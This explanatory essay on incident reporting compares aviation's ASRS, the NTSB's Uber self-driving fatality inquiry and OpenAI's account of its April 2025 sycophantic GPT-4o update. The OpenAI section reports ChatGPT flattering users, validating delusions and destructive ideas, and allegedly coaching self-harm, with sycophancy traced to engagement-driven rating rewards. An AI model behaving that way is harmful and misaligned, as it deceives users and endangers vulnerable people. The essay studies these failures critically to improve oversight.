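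People's reasons for reporting also affect what the database contains. Some people don't report because they have never heard of the scheme or think the event too minor. Someone who has broken a rule has an extra reason to report, because the waiver depends on filing. In 60 of the 125 hurry reports, the crew had deviated from a controller's clearance or from federal regulations.

The scheme received about 400 reports a month at first and now receives more than twenty times as many. The number would have risen even if flying had become far safer, because more people know about the form and can send it online. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, probably because the pandemic grounded so many flights. A rise in reports about an AI product would be just as ambiguous without a measure of how much people used it.

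Individual accounts may also be inaccurate. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* carries a notice that NASA does not verify the reports. According to the FAA, even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figure.

NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the scheme has prevented. It credits the reports with considerable influence on the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts non-essential activity at critical stages of a flight, and with changing a job title from "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring". These successes are plausible, but the claims come from the agency that runs the scheme.

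### What nine industries do

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They call ASRS the gold standard among voluntary systems that regulators don't run, but they did not find that every industry should copy it.

Most of the mandatory systems cover severe harm, and companies usually report to a regulator. Mandatory reporting can produce a lot of information. One analysis that Wei and Heim cite found that 90 per cent of the reports in a central US Food and Drug Administration database came from device manufacturers who had to file them. Mandatory reporting may also change behaviour. Another study found that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1 per cent where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general.

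Companies also look for gaps and vague wording in reporting laws that let them avoid reporting. Some state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies did not report these breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this loophole. Car manufacturers responded to vague federal requirements by denying that a fault was a safety defect, and in one case the manufacturer later recalled cars for the same fault.

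Voluntary systems collect reports of incidents that these duties leave out. In one hospital study, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm, so a duty to report only major harm would have missed nearly all of them. Wei and Heim found that agencies without regulatory powers usually run their systems for learning and without punishment, which can make reporters more willing to trust them. A regulator may have a reason not to seek reports if it fears they will reflect badly on its work. But regulators can act on the reports they receive, and Wei and Heim cite evidence that public reporting to regulators improves product safety. They suggest that an industry may need several systems, each with one purpose.

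The recipient of a confidential report knows who sent it, whereas only the reporter knows who sent an anonymous one. An ASRS report is confidential while an analyst might still need to telephone the reporter, and becomes anonymous when NASA returns the identification strip to the reporter. If reports are anonymous from the start, analysts can't make that call, and an investigator may be unable to follow up at all.

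The fear of reprisals that Reason described persists even in anonymous systems, and it also affects reporting inside companies. Studies that Wei and Heim cite found that staff worried about internal reporting systems when the law required their employer to pass on reports with names attached. An AI law that requires named reports could therefore make staff less candid in their company's own records.

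The Federal Railroad Administration set up a scheme similar to ASRS, which NASA also runs, but only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies took part. Some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Having a trusted organisation receive the reports was evidently not enough to persuade companies that reporting was worthwhile.

### When the error is the employer's decision

Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's voluntary systems suit AI. AI developers compete closely and have been reluctant to share technical information. The FAA runs some of its other reporting programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. Harms from general-purpose AI are also likely to cross many sectors and involve far more organisations and people than aviation incidents, which belong to a single industry.

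A pilot who misreads a clearance can report that mistake and receive a waiver for it. The tester in the chatbot case has broken no rule, so a waiver would not help her. She could usefully report her manager's decision to defer the ticket and the head of sales's decision to move the launch, but she risks dismissal for doing so, or a lawsuit for disclosing confidential information.

The FAA's waiver would not help a pilot with those risks either, since it covers only the FAA's penalties. A pilot who reports directly to NASA is protected from an angry employer because the employer does not find out. That confidentiality may be difficult to reproduce in AI. Thousands of crews fly similar approaches, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and their launch dates are public. An account of a company that cut its safety tests in November to beat a rival could identify the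 company, and perhaps the team, without naming either.

NASA would delete the identifying details. Here, those would include the launch date and the rival's product, without which readers would learn nothing about the pressure. An independent recipient could hold such reports until similar ones had arrived from several companies, then publish the pattern. This would protect people better, but it could take months, and with so few companies it might not work at all.

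An AI reporting scheme modelled on ASRS could still collect employees' reports of their own mistakes, such as a wrongly configured test, and probably should. To learn about decisions made above them, it would also need to protect employees from retaliation, which is a matter for whistleblower law, or give the company itself a reason to report.

### A safe harbour for developers

A safe harbour legally protects those who report in good faith from penalties, or from some uses of their reports. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends that policymakers pilot safe harbours to encourage "candid, early reporting". A pilot makes sense given what happened on the railways. The brief's seven recommendations also include a duty to report near misses and independent investigation of serious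 incidents.

The FAA's conditions are a useful starting point for AI incident reporting, but most would need changing. The ten-day limit transfers fairly well because it can run from the day the reporter became aware of the violation, and a developer may not learn about a harm until months after it happened.

The requirement that a violation be inadvertent is harder to apply. Nobody at the broadband company meant to mislead customers, but the decision to bring the launch forward was deliberate. A safe harbour that excluded every deliberate decision would exclude most of the facts about organisational pressure. It would be better to exclude companies that concealed a known danger or deliberately broke an explicit safety rule.

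The five-year condition could also discourage companies from reporting. A pilot can reasonably hope to avoid a finding for five years, but a developer with hundreds of millions of users may not be able to. After a single finding, the developer would have little incentive to volunteer anything until the period ended.

A safe harbour could let a company release a product recklessly, file a report and avoid the fine. The aviation scheme limits this risk by restricting only the FAA's use of the report itself. The FAA can still act on evidence from another source, and it can record a violation even when it waives the penalty. This safeguard is weaker for AI, because the company may hold the only logs and test records. Serious harm should therefore stay outside the safe harbour, as accidents do under the FAA's rules, and companies should have to report it whether or not they receive any protection.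 Immunity is better suited to near misses, because nobody has been harmed and the regulator would probably not have heard about them otherwise.

Companies raise a different objection, that candid reports invite litigation. A record that managers cut two weeks of tests to meet a date would be valuable to a customer's lawyer. Wei and Heim accept that organisations may fear legal or competitive consequences, and suggest that removing identifying information before sharing reports could help. ASRS offers less reassurance than companies might expect, because Section 91.25 restricts the FAA and does not mention private lawsuits. In practice, NASA protects reporters by destroying the original report, but a developer could hardly ask for the same treatment when investigators need the developer to preserve its records.

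Legislators could instead stop civil courts from using the report itself as evidence, but let them use the underlying emails, test results and tickets. The broadband customers could still prove their claims from the chatbot's messages and their bills, and ask for the ticket marked "after launch". They would lose only the company's explanation of what went wrong. People who do not know that an AI system harmed them would lose more, because they might only be able to find out from the report. A company that claims the protection should therefore also have to notify everyone it knows the incident affected.

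## What an outside investigation found behind the 2018 Uber test-vehicle death

A safe harbour relies on a company to explain its own failure. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, the explanation came from an outside agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates road crashes as well as air accidents. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) examines the software, the person at the wheel and her employer, Uber.

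The car was a Volvo that Uber's self-driving division had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. At about 10 pm Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a divided road, away from any crosswalk, as the car approached at about 45 mph (72 km/h).

### The last six seconds

The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then predicted where the object would go.

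| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
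| 1.5 | Other | Partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path. The software holds off braking for one second. |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown. |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it ignored the object's earlier positions. It therefore kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

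Uber had programmed the one-second delay for emergencies that called for very hard braking. It told investigators it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for a hazard that did not exist. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alert told the operator that it had begun. If, after that second, hard braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent a collision, the software would slow the car gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

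Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up with about one second left. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she had looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

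The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but a physical test by the British organisation Thatcham Research also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably. Uber and Volvo had two technical reasons for switching the system off. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. They had solved both problems by December 2018.

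### How investigators got the evidence

Federal law allows the Board to subpoena witnesses and records, but its report does not describe having to compel Uber to provide evidence. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department were formal parties to the investigation. Uber supplied the sensor data, the videos and a replay of what the software had detected. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* lists only two members of the group that examined Uber's operations: a Board investigator and Uber's head of system safety. This arrangement helps investigators understand the company's records, but it also lets the company take part in the inquiry into its own conduct.

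The Board does not assign blame, and the law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages. Both rules give a company less reason to withhold information. Legislators could give similar protection to a developer's own incident report, although an important difference is that the company does not write the Board's report.

Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that just before the crash she had been using a tablet Uber had installed for logging events. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Tempe police obtained records from video-streaming companies, which showed that her account had been playing a programme from 9.16 to 9.59 pm. Without these records, the Board might have wrongly identified distraction by Uber's equipment as an organisational cause of the crash.

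### What the Board found at Uber

Uber's test cars originally carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. In September and October 2017 Uber gave both jobs to a single operator, and Vasquez's training records show that she switched to the combined role on 25 October. Uber told the NTSB that it made this operational decision to run more test vehicles, and that a new tablet had made logging easier. The NTSB agreed about the tablet, but found that a lone operator had more to do and no colleague to notice hazards or remind her to watch the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two operators.

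Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors said in interviews that they rarely watched the recordings. According to documents Uber supplied, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained nine, although under its disciplinary rules, using a phone while operating a test vehicle would lead to dismissal. Uber recorded only the checks that found a violation, so the Board could not establish how often anyone had checked. The Board found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

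The self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no formal safety plan and no separate division for operational safety. Its head of operations was also its safety manager but had no experience in safety management. Although the NTSB also recorded that the division had a technical system safety team, the division did not properly manage the risks of testing on public roads.

The evidence about jaywalking shows that gap more clearly than the organisation chart does. Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing away from crosswalks, although the company knew about the hazard. It had used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for such people, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times.

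The Board formally determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against "automation complacency" as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Automation complacency is the loss of vigilance that often occurs when people supervise a machine that rarely fails. The Board also named Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

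"Inadequate safety culture" is the Board's interpretation of many separate omissions, some more important than others. Uber neglected its own drug-testing policy, but the Board found no evidence that Vasquez was impaired. The unwatched recordings are much more relevant, because regular reviews could have caught her using her phone. If an incident report records each omission, readers can judge which ones matter most.

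Earlier crashes would have given little warning. Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents involving its cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them. The 18 phone violations were better evidence of the risk that led to Herzberg's death, but a count of crashes would not have included them.

### Deadlines and an executive visit

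The Board's report contains one clear reference to a commercial motive: Uber's explanation that using one operator let it run more cars. The report contains no launch date, performance target or mention of pressure from a rival.

Press reports add all three. Within days of the crash, the *New York Times* described about 100 pages of internal Uber documents. According to The Verge's *Uber suffered from self-driving car problems before Sunday’s fatal crash*, these showed that Uber had hoped to offer driverless rides to the public by the end of the year, and that this goal was becoming less likely to be met. 12News relayed that Uber's cars were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per human intervention in Arizona, and that the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, was expected to visit the state in April. *Times* reporter Daisuke Wakabayashi told Cheddar that Uber was "racing to catch up"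 with Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company.

These accounts make pressure plausible, but they do not link the deadline or the visit to the removal of the second operator or the braking delay. The comparison with Waymo, whose cars drove about 5,600 miles per intervention, is also weak. Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash* notes that Waymo had reported its figure to California's regulators, whereas Uber's target came from internal documents about Arizona.

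In a statement attached to the report, the Board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that Uber had dropped the second operator partly because "everything was going so well". The documents raise a question about this official account because they show that the fleet was not doing well. It could not manage 13 miles between interventions, a distance slightly longer than the 11.2-mile test loop in Tempe. That figure dates from several months after Uber made the change, so it doesn't disprove Landsberg's explanation, but it suggests that the company may have been in a hurry as well as complacent.

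The official report mentions the missing operator and the wish for more cars, but not the end-of-year goal, the target or the visit. Readers cannot tell whether investigators looked into these and found no connection, or never looked into them. The Rogers Commission, by contrast, reported that it had investigated the rumour about the State of the Union address and found nothing. An incident report should likewise list the pressures that investigators considered and ruled out.

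### Who answered for the death

In March 2019, eight months before the Board adopted its report, an Arizona county prosecutor announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Uber reportedly settled a claim by Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which KTNV reported carried a minimum of one year in prison. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment and accepted three years of supervised probation, according to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Gizmodo wrote, "In this case, it's the human," treating the plea as the answer to a long debate about who was to blame.

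The case for holding her accountable is strong. Uber had taught her the phone policy, and she had signed an agreement to follow its rules for operating the cars. She put the phone in the console before setting off, and on an earlier pass along the same stretch she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. Watching the road was her main task, and other road users depended on her doing it. Even a just culture does not excuse recklessness, and choosing to stream a television show at the wheel is hard to describe as an honest mistake.

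An article on the website Visual Expert argues the opposite. It calls the Board's conclusion "astonishing" because the Board named Vasquez's failure as the only probable cause after explaining at length that people are bad at watching reliable machines and that Uber had given her that job. Research that the Board cites does show that people are worse at detecting failures in automated systems that seldom fail, and Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode. But this explains why her attention might drift better than it explains why she would watch a television show, even though the Board called her distraction a typical effect of complacency.

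Reason's substitution test, which compares a person with their peers, cannot be applied properly to Vasquez because Uber did not record its checks on operators. Uber had caught 18 other operators breaking the phone policy. If it found them in a few dozen checks, phone use was common and the fault lay largely with supervision, but if it carried out thousands, Vasquez was an exception.

Vasquez's conviction is defensible on the evidence, but it doesn't show that her managers' decisions were sound. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) reported that Robert Sumwalt, the Board's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by the company. Only Vasquez faced a criminal charge. Other operators may conclude that they should say as little as possible to investigators, particularly because the bar on using the Board's reports in court covers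 civil claims for damages but not prosecutions.

### What Uber changed, and what happened at Cruise

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. It put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. The new software accounts for jaywalkers, keeps an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and brakes without the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided hitting Herzberg.

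Uber also created a separate safety department and let any employee request a halt to testing. It expected to finish introducing a full safety management system by 2024. Laing (2020), in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*, reported that Uber had promised to publish more safety information. But Uber agreed to sell the division to Aurora, another self-driving company, in December 2020, so it never completed the plan itself.

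Other companies had less reason to change. By November 2019 Arizona still had no specific safety requirements for tests with an operator on board, so a competitor could have tested there just as Uber had. Federal regulators invited developers to submit voluntary safety self-assessments. The NTSB counted 16 submissions, while California alone had issued testing permits to 62 developers.

In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it tried to pull over. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its response. In its January 2024 report, the firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise staff had tried to show officials a video of the dragging, but connection problems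 probably prevented some officials from seeing it properly, and the staff did not mention the dragging themselves. The review recorded organisational causes mainly for Cruise's failure to tell regulators everything, rather than for the collision itself.

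## What OpenAI's account of the April 2025 GPT-4o update says and omits

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its chatbot, ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company itself, rather than an outside investigator or law firm, published two accounts of what had happened. The second describes what evidence OpenAI had before the launch, but not what it hoped to gain or who approved the release.

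### From release to rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI had launched it in May 2024 and had since made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The rest come from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

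| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases a version of GPT-4o that staff call GG. |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the next version, HH. |
| Friday 25 April | HH reaches all users. Sam Altman, the chief executive, posts that it has "improved both intelligence and personality". |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of complaints, OpenAI decides that HH is not behaving as it should. Late that night it changes the standing instructions that the model receives. |
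| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins to restore GG, which takes about 24 hours. |
| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes a short explanation. |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes a longer one. |

The flattery was easy to spot. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More worryingly, people reported that the chatbot was supporting delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

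OpenAI told users that the restored version gave "more balanced responses". But Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included GG, the restored version. They report that OpenAI did not want to go back any further because GG had improved the model's maths, science and coding. OpenAI did not mention this trade-off in either of its explanations, so a reader would probably conclude that the problem ended with the rollback. Treating GG as the normal version, when it had the same fault to a lesser degree, looks like an early step in the normalisation of deviance.

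### How user ratings changed the model

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". The post of 2 May described the training in more detail. Engineers take a model already trained on a large amount of data and train it further on examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt and receives a score for each, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe or helpful, and engineers choose how much each signal counts.

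For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means the answer was bad, but users sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them.

Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 4 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90 per cent of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.7 to 4.5. If its share falls to 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 7.0 to 6.2. These numbers are invented, and neither of OpenAI's posts gives the real weights.

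OpenAI blamed the ratings only in part. It had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the primary signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This is a good example of what Dekker calls "unruly technology". Hill and Valentino-DeVries heard much the same explanation from people at the company, so their reporting doesn't independently confirm it.

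### The decision to launch

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's maths, coding, personality and overall usefulness, and the results were generally good. It also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of people using the old version. These users seemed to like the update. But some expert testers, who try each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", said its behaviour felt slightly off.

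OpenAI's launch process did not include a test specifically for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, discouraged sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

OpenAI wrote that it had to decide whether the testers' subjective concerns were enough on their own to justify holding back the update. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call". Boisjoly was in a similar position to the testers the night before *Challenger*'s launch, when he could not quantify his concern about the cold.

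These admissions are useful because they cover the decision, the evidence for it and the dissent, which are three of the organisational facts that a report should record. OpenAI's first post, on 29 April, mentioned neither the testers' doubts nor the choice to overrule them, so anyone who read only that post would have learned about a training mistake. Willison (2025), a software developer who had called the first post "relatively thin", compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

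OpenAI and its employees have described the internal dissent differently. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH was too eager to keep people talking and to validate them, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion never reached the formal test results. The difference matters because it is much easier to overrule a report that the model seems "slightly off" than a warning about something the company's own rules discourage. The original messages, with their dates, would show which warning the decision-makers received.

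OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, try some updates on volunteers first and publish the known limitations of even small updates. It set no deadlines for these changes and named nobody as responsible for them. At least some related work followed. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the standard safety tests for future models would include emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide risk.

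The posts give no target date or commercial goal for the update, and they identify whoever approved it only as "we". A reader can't tell from them whether the update had a deadline. OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the results it looks at in A/B tests but didn't explain which patterns it considered good.

### Daily return rates and an earlier deadline

Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned of one of those patterns from four employees, who said that people who used HH in the A/B test were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. Nick Turley, who heads ChatGPT and oversaw the update, said that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023, a controversial step at the time. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

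Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company pays attention to whether people return to ChatGPT because this shows that it is useful enough to come back to. People do return to useful products, but someone in distress who talks to a chatbot for hours every day also counts as a returning user.

OpenAI already had a reason to be careful with this measure. In autumn 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and studied 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. ChatGPT may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, a higher return rate could mean that more people who needed help were coming back.

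Some staff had raised concerns years earlier. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her warning concerned an earlier model, but a full account of the dissent would include it.

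There is less evidence that anyone rushed the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report no deadline for HH and do not identify the person who approved it. Their clearest evidence of competitive pressure dates from October 2025, when Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He said that a newer, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A linked memo included a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. This commercial target came six months too late to explain the decision to release HH.

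The evidence of a deadline is better for the original GPT-4o, released a year earlier. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that some of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to speed through tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with building biological weapons, to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. Testers fitted the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

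OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but recognised that the launch had been stressful, and it committed to allowing more time in future. A member of the team that ran the tests said that a week was enough to complete them, though the timing had been "squeezed". He had warned the company's safety advisers that they would have limited time to analyse the results. In April he had also agreed with Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier iteration of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

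The fallback plan was sensible because it gave managers an alternative to releasing an unsafe model or missing the date, and incident reports should record this kind of detail. But the tests covered weapons and cyberattacks, so a second week of them would probably not have revealed that a later version flattered people. The *Post*'s evidence makes time pressure at OpenAI more plausible, but doesn't show that it affected the April 2025 release.

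### What the lawsuits allege

Lawyers for people who died or who say ChatGPT harmed them make much stronger claims. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that it had put profit ahead of children's safety and that ChatGPT had given their son detailed instructions.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer to the court, the company blamed his improper use of the product and noted that its terms prohibit asking for advice about suicide, Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. OpenAI also claimed that the complaint quoted his conversations selectively and that he had told ChatGPT he first had suicidal thoughts at 11. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response "disturbing" and said that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act. The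 conversations OpenAI submitted are sealed, so outsiders cannot check either side's account against them.

After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, without saying that this caused Adam's death.

The lawsuits concern GPT-4o's behaviour over months, whereas HH was in general use for only a few days, so their outcomes may establish little about the decision of 25 April. Some concern much later events. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a claim over the death of Bowen Wan in February 2026, the day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app. Her parents allege that the model planned her withdrawal from epilepsy medication over about 25 days. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued.

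In February 2026 the California Superior Court in San Francisco coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The group had grown to 33 cases by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would shield it from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families say ChatGPT is a defective product because OpenAI designed it to favour emotional intimacy over safety.

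State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight others on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states claim that OpenAI used sycophancy to increase engagement and moved from one release to the next with too little safety testing. These claims relate to the commercial goals and deadlines that OpenAI's account omits, but they have not been proven.

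In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss a suit against OpenAI brought for the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI had objected that his mother's estate was already suing over the same events in state court. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, Seeborg decided that the two cases were different enough to run at the same time. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to either death.

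Plaintiffs may eventually obtain OpenAI's launch schedules and approval messages, though a settlement could keep them private. These documents would be much better evidence than former employees' recollections.

### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI received the first warnings before HH was finished. In March 2025, Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from users who wrote that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was how the new behaviour "got on our radar".

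OpenAI had access to far more evidence than those emails, but its investigators did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. They were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material.

Users alerted OpenAI again in April, and this time the company acted within days. But users who believed the flattery had no reason to complain, so OpenAI was least likely to hear from those at greatest risk.

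On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users showed signs of three kinds of distress. The numbers of people in the table are based on Hill and Valentino-DeVries's figure of 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of users in a given week | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, which also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
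| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI produced these estimates by measuring how often signs of each problem appeared in real conversations. It identified the signs using detailed guides that it wrote and outside clinicians reviewed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its safety team analysed a statistical sample. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved. One person can also appear in more than one category, so adding the rows together could count some people more than once.

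Small detection errors can greatly change the estimate when the signs are this rare. Suppose 700 people in a million (0.07 per cent) really show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users, or about 1,000 people, would raise the estimate to 0.17 per cent unless OpenAI corrected for those mistakes. One that made no false alarms but missed half of the real cases would give 0.035 per cent. OpenAI discussed this trade-off in a footnote but did not give its detector's error rates.

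The estimates also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some users would have been ill anyway, and some may have found the conversations helpful. Mental health professionals told the *Times* that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5 to 15 per cent of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. But that range describes people who might be vulnerable, so it doesn't contradict a count of people showing signs in one week.

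The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases are much stronger evidence of serious harm than a flagged message, but the count includes only people the reporters could find.

These figures cannot show whether HH, or GG before it, made distress more common among users. That would require estimates from before and after each release, and OpenAI's figures cover the autumn. If OpenAI has kept conversations from the spring, it might still be able to apply its October method to them.

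### An incident without a date

Investigators could time the Uber car's collision with Elaine Herzberg to a fraction of a second. But a harmful relationship with a chatbot may develop over weeks, and each message may look harmless on its own. The incident could have begun with the release of GG, a particular conversation or a user's first delusion, and it may become obvious only when the person reaches hospital.

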